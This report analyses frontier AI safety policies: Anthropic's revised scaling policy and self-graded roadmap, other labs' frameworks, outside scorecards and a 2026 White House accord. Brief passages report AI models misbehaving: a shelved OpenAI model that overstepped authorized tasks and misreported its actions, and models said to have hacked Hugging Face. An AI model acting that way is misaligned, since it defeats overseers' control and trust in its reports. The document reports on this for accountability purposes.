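An appendix to version 3.4 sets out three commitments that depend on how Anthropic compares with its competitors. Two of them could require a delay.

The first applies if Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and must delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

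The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of its own. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay if it has not yet done so.

The third concerns individual safeguards. If a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. Anthropic does not have to delay anything in the meantime.

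Neither duty to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. If Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of one another and one competitor has weak safeguards, Anthropic does not have a clear lead and cannot say that all its competitors are safe. It would "strongly consider" a pause but would not be required to pause. Anthropic gives this same situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, so the gap is deliberate.

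Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Both approaches could lead to the same safeguards, but they differ when evidence about competitors is poor, which Anthropic expects to be common. The old text then left the stronger safeguards in place, while the new text leaves Anthropic with only its own plans.

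### The AI research threshold

Both delay duties depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and AI doing the research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

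Progress in AI compounds, so doubling its rate more than doubles the gain in a year. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. If two such years of progress happened in one, the gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

Anthropic has also changed the baseline for this progress. Version 3.0 used the pace of 2018 to 2024. Under version 3.4, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. If progress sped up after 2024 for reasons other than AI, the new threshold is harder to reach. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

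*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In a system card dated the day before, it had placed its newest model below the threshold but called that assessment uncertain. The measured acceleration had already been close to the limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted August risk report.

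Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to completing ambitious security research projects, keeping and analyzing records of all critical AI development, and testing Claude's behavior systematically. It must also become better than participants in its bug bounty programs at finding ways around its safeguards, and publish risk reports on all of this with outside review. Under version 2.2, a similar threshold would have required, at minimum, security against state-level theft. Anthropic also expected to require a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. But Anthropic had never defined that security standard, and the escape clause might have allowed it to use a lower one.

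The announcement left it unclear whether the delay duties could now apply. Anthropic defines "highly capable" as a property of a model, and it decided that its newest model did not qualify. But the first delay duty also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and the company has not said which future models it had in mind or when it expects them. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides such questions of interpretation.

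### The dispute over the rewrite

The first of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

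Second, the US government had moved slowly on safety and turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND called its top security standard "currently not possible" and said that meeting it would likely require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

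According to the collective action argument, if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do research on the most advanced models. This argument justifies dropping the promise only if Anthropic's pause would do little to slow or influence the others. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but note that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act, which a risk report is unlikely to do.

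Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He expected some readers to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself.

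Karnofsky was right about the text, but critics objected to how Anthropic had presented it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had contrasted the policy with vaguer promises, called it an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. The opening line of version 2.2 gave the same impression, but the escape clause was in footnote 17.

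The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and that Karnofsky's new strategy relied on aspirational goals. That description fits the pause and security against states, but some firm promises remain, because the reporting and procedural duties are specific and several of them are new. However, none of those duties requires Anthropic to stop, and the promise to stop had mattered most to the policy's supporters.

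Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. They considered three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to claim that its own contribution to the risk was small. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise and explain why. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

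They still thought Anthropic could have promised more, regardless of what competitors do. For example, it could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its roadmap goals, or required board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Either would have been a fairly small burden. They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything new in return.

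The events of 2026 offer some support for the argument that companies are less willing to declare a threshold crossed when doing so triggers demanding obligations. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case on the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like, and it published a report on sabotage risk anyway. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold. In November, when crossing the remaining, more demanding threshold no longer required a pause, Anthropic declared that threshold met before any current model had met it. But AI had also improved a great deal in those nine months, and companies have separate legal reasons to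 disclose risks in a prospectus.

### Other companies' frameworks

OpenAI, like Anthropic, wrote a clause about competitors into its safety framework. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model at the High level needed sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needed them during development. An internal advisory group made recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decided. OpenAI could lower its requirements if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It first had to confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it had to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions were more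 specific than those in Anthropic's old footnote, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, judged for itself whether it had met them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 paired critical capability levels with security and deployment measures. The company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This wording made much of the framework conditional a year before Anthropic openly did the same with its own.

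Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, was firmer about stopping. Meta would halt development of a model at its critical risk level and would not release one at its high risk level. But Meta defined both levels by whether the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a competitor's release of an equally dangerous model could take Meta's below the threshold even without a separate escape clause.

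xAI, now part of SpaceX, used numbers in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. Before deployment, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as weapons, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. Both limits are precise, but the second is undemanding, since a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass.

The companies could revise these texts themselves, so a buyer should look for a later edition before relying on any of them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared the frameworks of 12 companies, including these, and found common elements such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights, conditions for stopping deployment or development, and procedures for updating the policy. The comparison is useful for finding what a company has left out. But two companies can both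 have a condition for stopping even though one promises to stop and the other promises only to consider stopping.

### Conduct that the text does not predict

A framework's wording cannot show whether the company follows it. Outsiders learned that Anthropic had fallen short of its policy in several ways during the first year because Anthropic disclosed it. The company had finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and, in one area, used tests that weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work.

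A company can also do more than its framework requires. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The company had removed its general promise to take this kind of step nine months earlier.

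Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral (Amodei, 2026). He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted to slow it down. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that building AI safely was impossible. That resembles the old promise, but he gave no threshold, and only the company would judge whether safe development was impossible. Anthropic could also resume releases at any time without breaching version 3.4, unless one of the two delay duties applies.

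## One self-graded roadmap, goal by goal

Companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to compare their safety goals with what they later did. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is an exception. Since February 2026, the company has set 12 dated goals and closed seven, and it keeps a public log of its grades and changes. The log covers one company for less than ten months, so readers can learn little from it about how self-graded goals work in general. It is still a useful record of how a company grades itself when no outsider can overrule its grades.

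Anthropic describes the goals as ambitious but achievable. It has said it will set new ones as it achieves them and keep the old ones available. It can change a goal at any time, but says it "will strive to avoid" making one less ambitious simply because it can't carry it out. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is firmer about reporting, and requires each risk report to discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet. Anthropic would therefore breach the policy if it left a missed goal out of the next risk report, though not by missing the goal itself.

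### The goals and their grades

The table combines the log in Anthropic's roadmap, as it stood in late November, with Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the original wording and dates. All dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

| Goal | Set | Original target | Later changes | Anthropic's grade | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | February | April 1 | None | Completed (logged April 2) | Descriptions and deadlines for two projects |
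| Write an internal report on data retention | February | April 1 | No follow-on goal | Completed March 29 | Announcements only |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | February | July 1 | None | Fulfilled (logged July 8) | The Advanced AI Framework |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | February | October 1 | One deadline reworded July 10 | Retired October 19 | The Constitution, system cards and risk reports |
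| Beat bug bounty participants at finding ways past the filters | February | January 1, 2027 | None | Completed October 6 | Summary results |
| Plan a highly secure research environment (Phase 1) | April | May 15 | Moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved" in substance | A short description |
| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a specific model | April | September 30 | Renamed | "Broadly achieved" in full | A short description and a research post |
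| Make most of a list of security improvements | February | July 1, 2027 | Two areas added October 19 | Pending | |
| Automate investigations of attacks | February | January 1, 2027 | None | Pending | |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | February | January 1, 2027 | None | Pending | |
| Publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators | October | December 15 | None | Pending | |
| Publish proposals on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | October | January 15, 2027 | None | Pending | |

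### Goals that Anthropic counts as met

The two goals due in April were preparatory steps, and Anthropic was "highly confident" of meeting both when it set them. One was to choose and begin security research projects. The other was to write a report on data retention, including the "zero data retention" terms Anthropic offers many customers to reassure them that their sensitive information is safe. Those terms also make misuse harder to detect.

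Anthropic finished the report three days early. According to the goal's summary, the company would then set new roadmap goals, but the details allowed it to announce instead that it wasn't setting any. It did this on May 5, explaining that it already had a major project on retention for certain future models and that other internal processes would continue the work. A customer with zero-retention terms therefore knows that the company's practices may change, but not what the report recommended.

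Anthropic counted its Advanced AI Framework toward the policy goal. Outsiders can read the framework and judge whether its proposals are ambitious. Anthropic logged this grade a week after the deadline, and the log entry does not include the framework's publication date.

The goal of tracing outputs addresses the risk that attackers will alter a model after Anthropic has trained it. If the company can verify which model weights produced an output, it can detect a substitution. Anthropic reported that its prototype runs on its production systems and that the company began signing all its internal model traffic while building it. The signing has already caught one harmless fault. Anthropic also renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it decided that high assurance didn't require the narrower approach the first name suggested. The prototype may therefore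 not provide the proof that the original goal described. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a research post on the subject, so outsiders have more to examine here than they do for most of the other grades.

Anthropic gave the most detailed results for its red-teaming goal. Red-teaming means attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic aimed to develop an internal method at least as good at getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. It had only moderate confidence that it would succeed.

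It built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from the bounty program, against three generations of its biological weapons filters, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

These results are impressive, but the reported comparison differs from the goal in two ways. It covers only biological weapons, and it sets the system against the best single submission for each question and filter, while the goal concerned what all the participants could find together. Hundreds of people might find many different weaknesses even if none of them submits the best attack. Anthropic did judge its findings "more substantial in aggregate", the test it had set. It has not published the scoring method or the full comparison, but it plans a longer post. The results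 also measure how good the attacks are, so they give a buyer no evidence that the filters are hard to defeat.

### One delay and one retirement

The secure research environment would simulate, on a very small scale, how Anthropic could work under extreme security. Its planned features included isolated networks, limited remote connections and physical security controls. Only Phase 1 had a deadline, and that phase consisted of listing the components needed and doing a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

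On May 5, ten days before that deadline, Anthropic postponed it to September 30 to free resources for its broader list of security improvements. It had also become skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had made the inventory and built prototype environments to measure how much the security would slow its work. It graded the goal as broadly achieved, although it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls".

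Phase 1, as Anthropic defined it, didn't include the missing controls, though their absence looks like a shortfall against the project description. The prototypes went beyond Phase 1. The analysis of costs and timelines is a more awkward omission because Phase 1 required it. Anthropic wrote that it had tested productivity costs and explored the systems that would take longest to change, but it didn't say it had finished the analysis.

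The company attributed the delay to a change of priorities, which is consistent with its aim of not weakening goals merely because it can't execute them. But outsiders would struggle to tell a change of priorities from an inability to execute. A security team without enough people for two projects has to put one first, and could honestly describe the other's delay either way.

One goal concerned Claude's Constitution, the document in which Anthropic explains how it wants its models to behave. The company said it would keep the public version current, check a sample of its training data against it, assess its models' behavior with methods that include interpretability (examining a model's internal workings), and thoroughly red-team its own arguments that the models are safe.

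In July, Anthropic reworded the deadline for updating the public version. It had planned to publish within 90 days of an internal update, but the 90 days now begin when it deploys a model trained on the updated text. If the company revised the text on January 1 and deployed a model trained on it on May 1, the deadline would move from April 1 to July 30. Anthropic called this a clarification, though it allows more time. The new rule may be sensible, since an unused draft affects nobody.

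Anthropic retired the whole goal on October 19, 18 days after its target date. It reported that it had kept the Constitution up to date and used interpretability evidence in all recent system cards. It said it had stopped routinely checking training data because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It said it had also red-teamed its safety arguments, "though not as extensively as we had intended", and gave no reason for falling short. The company said it was reconsidering which alignment goals would be most effective.

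The red-teaming shortfall is surprising because Anthropic had high confidence that it would deliver the parts of its alignment assessments that did not involve interpretability, which on a plain reading included red-teaming. It had only moderate confidence in the interpretability part, which it did deliver.

The retirement also left part of the Responsible Scaling Policy unclear. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold. The policy says that at this threshold the company "will" carry out systematic alignment assessments and use red-teaming to test its auditing methods. But a footnote describes that list as a summary of plans set out elsewhere, including in the roadmap, which no longer has a goal for this work.

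### How many goals Anthropic met

By its own account, Anthropic achieved six of the seven goals it has closed. It met five as written and one after moving the deadline, and it retired the seventh. The other five goals are pending. The five met as written include two that Anthropic logged as complete one day and seven days after their deadlines, because it may have finished the work before updating the page.

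| What counts as "met" | Goals met, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Anthropic says it achieved the goal, even after a delay | 6 |
| As above, with the original deadline still in place | 5 |
| As above, with a stated completion date on or before the deadline | 3 |
| As above, but the finished product is public in full, whatever the date | 1 |

The last row counts only the policy framework, but its count would be two if the research post fully documents the prototype for tracing outputs. The total also depends on how goals are grouped. Anthropic's archive puts the launch of the security research and both resulting projects under a single heading, which gives four completed goals and one retired.

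Anthropic does not say anywhere in the log that it missed a goal. An independent grader would probably have marked the Constitution goal as partly missed, because the deadline had passed and the company acknowledged doing less than it intended. Anthropic's first risk report after the October changes is due by February 2027 and must discuss any failures, so readers can check whether it includes this goal.

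### The goals due in December and January

By early December, neither of the new policy deadlines had passed. Anthropic still listed both goals as pending in late November, although it had already done related work. Four days before it set the first goal, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. It intends to draw on that experience in its proposal, which should cover how governments can support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

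In a November essay, Amodei outlined possible legislation that included embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of AI development, the subjects of the two goals. Anthropic could decide that the essay, or a fuller version, satisfies one of them. It has not said so, and Amodei describes the essay as an early outline.

The January goal will be hard to fail, because Anthropic can meet it by either publishing a proposal or explaining why it decided not to. The data retention goal had the same structure. A company that doesn't know whether a proposal will be useful has good reason to write a goal this way, but meeting it would show only that the company published something on time.

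### The 2024 report on missed requirements

Anthropic had graded itself once before, in October 2024, when it disclosed four shortfalls from the first year of its original policy. These included late tests, missing techniques and tests that were not designed to establish the required safety margin.

The sixfold margin was meant to allow for further scaling between tests, but the company had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The fourth shortfall was that it had replaced some of the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, and an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring that update.

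It responded mostly by changing the rules. It doubled the testing interval, removed the ambiguity about placeholder tasks, and noted in the policy that its methods could not yet give confident predictions about the margin. It also began tracking missing techniques systematically. It concluded from the review that its policies needed more flexibility and that it should track compliance better.

Some of these changes were reasonable, since a margin that nobody can measure is a poor requirement. But in three of the four cases, the company moved the rule closer to what it had already done. It did something similar in 2026, when it moved one deadline, reworded another and retired a goal.

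The 2024 review was stricter about lateness. The old testing interval was a requirement, so Anthropic reported a three-day delay as a shortfall. When it logged the policy goal seven days after the deadline in July 2026, it didn't say whether the goal had been met on time.

### What outsiders can check

The log and archive let outsiders check Anthropic's account of its own changes. A June copy of Anthropic's online roadmap gives September 15 as one of the security research deadlines. On July 29, the company logged this as a typing error for September 30. Between June and late November, it recorded every change to a goal's summary in the log or the archive. Readers can also compare each grade with the goal's original wording, which reveals the gaps in the red-teaming and secure environment goals.

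Checking the work itself is much harder. Nobody outside the company can read the data retention report or inspect the secure prototypes, and the public roadmap is redacted. Full-time employees see the complete version and can anonymously report breaches of the policy. The company would therefore take some risk by publishing a false grade, though employees are less likely to report one that is merely generous.

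A sincere assessment can also be wrong. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low in its first risk report, in February. It later raised the rating to low because the report had not considered the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. Readers had no way to know that the first rating was mistaken until Anthropic itself disclosed the error. The company also wrote that similar problems were now more likely.

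Outsiders also can't tell how difficult most of the goals were, because they don't know how much of the work Anthropic had already done when it set them. Anthropic's confidence ratings help a little, as does its remark that its practices were "already fairly similar" to the alignment assessments in the Constitution goal. A high success rate may reflect good execution, easy goals or both.

### Whether public goals make a company act

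Anthropic's main argument for the roadmap is that public deadlines are a "forcing function" that makes departments with different managers finish work they would otherwise put off. As evidence, it cites its earlier policy, which led it to develop increasingly accurate filters for chemical and biological weapons content.

That evidence supports a stricter mechanism than the roadmap. The earlier policy was meant to require safeguards for training and launching new models, so a team that fell behind on them could delay a product, which a late roadmap goal does not do.

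The roadmap's record as a forcing function is mixed. Anthropic finished the red-teaming goal almost three months early, and one research project led to a security measure that it now uses throughout its internal systems. The public goals may have helped produce both results, but the company might have done the same work without announcing it. In May, however, it decided that a public goal on data retention would add no pressure beyond that of its internal processes. On the same day, it postponed the secure environment goal in favor of another project.

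Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. They still support the roadmap, because concrete near-term goals make it easier to judge whether the company's plans are realistic. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects more broadly that aspirational goals are fine alongside hard commitments, but that Anthropic no longer has any hard commitments.

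The objection that Anthropic grades its own work is strongest when the work stays private, as with the secure environment, and much weaker for a policy proposal that anyone can read. Anthropic could address much of this objection without making any goal binding by having an outside reviewer examine the unpublished work and publish a separate grade.

Self-reporting has also revealed more than some critics expected. Mowshowitz was skeptical of Anthropic's risk reports at first, but wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong. The August report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. His view depended on the assumption that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the roadmap also have to make.

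Anthropic's roadmap appears to be the only one so far with dated goals, public grades and an archive of earlier wording. In March, Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would adopt roadmaps too.

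## How companies have kept their public pledges

Nobody outside Anthropic can overrule its roadmap grades, but outsiders have graded AI companies on their promises to governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) graded companies on their 2023 pledges and found public evidence for only about half of what they had promised.

### Scores on the 2023 White House pledges

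Apple joined the 15 original signers in July 2024. Each of the 16 companies made eight commitments: to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on models, research harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits commitments that mention particular models to those more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The text does not specify whether "current" means July 2023 or the day a new model comes out. On the second reading, these commitments would not apply to a new model slightly weaker than a rival's best. For companies that signed in September 2023, the baseline was their own most advanced model. All the companies intended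 the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues took effect.

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledges' own words. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. The team did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis. Two members scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

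The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3), while Apple came last with 13.3. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association for the largest developers, averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7. Part of that gap may exist because some pledges, such as protecting model weights, have little relevance to companies that mostly build products on other developers' models.

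Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none scored above two-thirds. The study gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but the higher figure is impossible, because even if the other five companies all scored two-thirds, the average would be only 21 percent. Anthropic was the only company that disclosed a program for detecting insider threats. Scores were also low for rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34.4 percent), which is surprising because companies have good reason to advertise bounties.

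A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent but secret security would get the same score as a company with no security, and only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that full openness about security could weaken it. But they argue that for each security point, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn it, so the others could probably say more without harm.

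Some points were also easy to earn. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on marking AI-generated content, but half of them made no audio or image models and had nothing to mark. All 16 got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium, though the researchers were not sure that members shared information about risks there. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of some abuse.

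The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, but they would have agreed on roughly 50 percent if each had awarded points at random about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague pledges, such as "empowering trust and safety teams", for which they gave a point only to Google and Inflection. Differences of one or two points between companies therefore mean very little, including OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic.

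The individual indicators are more useful to a buyer than the totals. OpenAI scored highest overall but did not get the points for reporting its models' limitations or appropriate uses, both of which a customer would want to know. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they earned by agreeing to let a federal institute test their models.

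The study can't show what the pledges changed. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but would have done so anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues suggest that signers publish a report six months after making a pledge, partly so that readers can tell what the pledge changed.

### Why scorers disagree

Two nonprofits score a wider range of safety practices. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on risks from advanced AI and gives companies letter grades in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans.

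SaferAI scores the text of frontier safety frameworks using a method described in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025). The paper applies 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, to the frameworks of 12 companies. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. The elements most often missing included numerical limits on acceptable risk and defined points at which the company would pause development.

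| Company | Wang and colleagues, to end of 2024 | SaferAI, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 35% | C+ |
| Google | 76.7% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | 22% | D |
| xAI | Did not sign | 18% | D |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a score of 83 percent while another scorer gives it 33. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any step that met a minimum standard, whereas SaferAI compared companies with mature safety-critical industries. The scorers also assessed different things. SaferAI graded the written frameworks and ranked Meta slightly above Google, while the institute's experts considered a broader set of practices and ranked Meta well below Google.

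All three scorers put OpenAI and Anthropic at the top. This is some evidence that the two companies disclose more than the others, but weaker evidence that they are safer, because each scorer relied heavily on what companies chose to publish. The scores are also at least a year old. SaferAI's 35 percent for Anthropic is for a policy that no longer exists, because Anthropic has since dropped its pause commitment.

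### The Seoul pledges

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, were easier to check in one respect. The companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and anyone could see whether they had. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one, according to METR's comparison of the frameworks.

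The signers also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. SaferAI's results suggest that companies did much less about this part of the pledge, which was the most demanding. A company that publishes a framework without defining when it would pause has kept its promise to publish, but it is almost impossible to test whether it is keeping its promise to stop.

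### What companies did when a pledge had a cost

A score based on documents is weak evidence of what a company does when keeping a promise becomes inconvenient. The four cases here are well documented, but they are too few and too prominent to show how often companies keep their promises.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people and promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Computing power was scarce, and product teams wanted it too. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing sources familiar with the team's work, that the team never received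 that share and that the company repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

The evidence strongly suggests that OpenAI did not keep this promise, but the wording would make a breach hard to prove. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured, and the four years don't end until July 2027. The promise was also smaller than many readers assumed, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not of what it would have later. If the company had 100,000 chips then and 500,000 two years later, the pledge would cover 20,000 chips, or 4 percent of the later total.

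The 2023 pledges committed companies to publishing reports on the capabilities, limitations and safety test results of significant new models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published a short model card, a document similar to a system card, about three weeks later. Zeff (2025) reported in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* that the company considered the first release experimental. Sixty British lawmakers later accused Google of violating the Seoul pledges, and Google replied that it was honoring them.

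Neither pledge set a deadline for a model's report, so Google could argue that a late report still met them. But many people used the model during those three weeks without the information the report was supposed to give them. A customer who wants to avoid this could ask for the documentation before a new model replaces the old one in its service.

xAI missed a deadline that would have cost it little to meet. In February 2025, it published a draft safety framework for the Paris summit and said it would release an updated version within three months. The date passed in May, and xAI published its *Risk Management Framework* in August. The work consisted mostly of writing a document, so the delay suggests that the promise had low priority. Outsiders noticed it only because xAI had named a period.

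OpenAI made a larger sacrifice in September 2026, when it canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was supposed to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex. According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on a test of whether it stayed within its authorized tasks and another of whether it accurately reported its actions.

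The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes delay a product for safety reasons. It is less clear that OpenAI was keeping a public promise, because this model failed on deception and obedience, which the thresholds in OpenAI's April 2025 framework did not cover. OpenAI may therefore have held itself to a stricter standard than its published one. A customer could not have predicted the decision from the framework, and could not count on the same decision next time.

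In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. News from the same week supports that worry. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to company emails, executives had pushed for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks.

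### The White House accord of September 2026

The day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, it signed the White House accord along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The official title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has four points:

- Each company will adopt internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models behave as intended.
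- Each will give its oversight staff enough authority to prevent models from hacking or otherwise misusing computer systems.
- Each will hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work.
- Each will set up a board committee to review the reports of the internal and external auditors.

The accord has no stated penalty. Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcement, and noted that President Trump left the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer-protection agency, out of his list of agencies that could deal with misuse of the models. In October, the government's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

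The accord originally had no dates either. The companies and the task force agreed on dates at a meeting on December 3, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, unless the company describes the team |
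| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names one |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the announcement appears, and what it contains |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Little, and a company that aimed to meet but didn't would still have complied |

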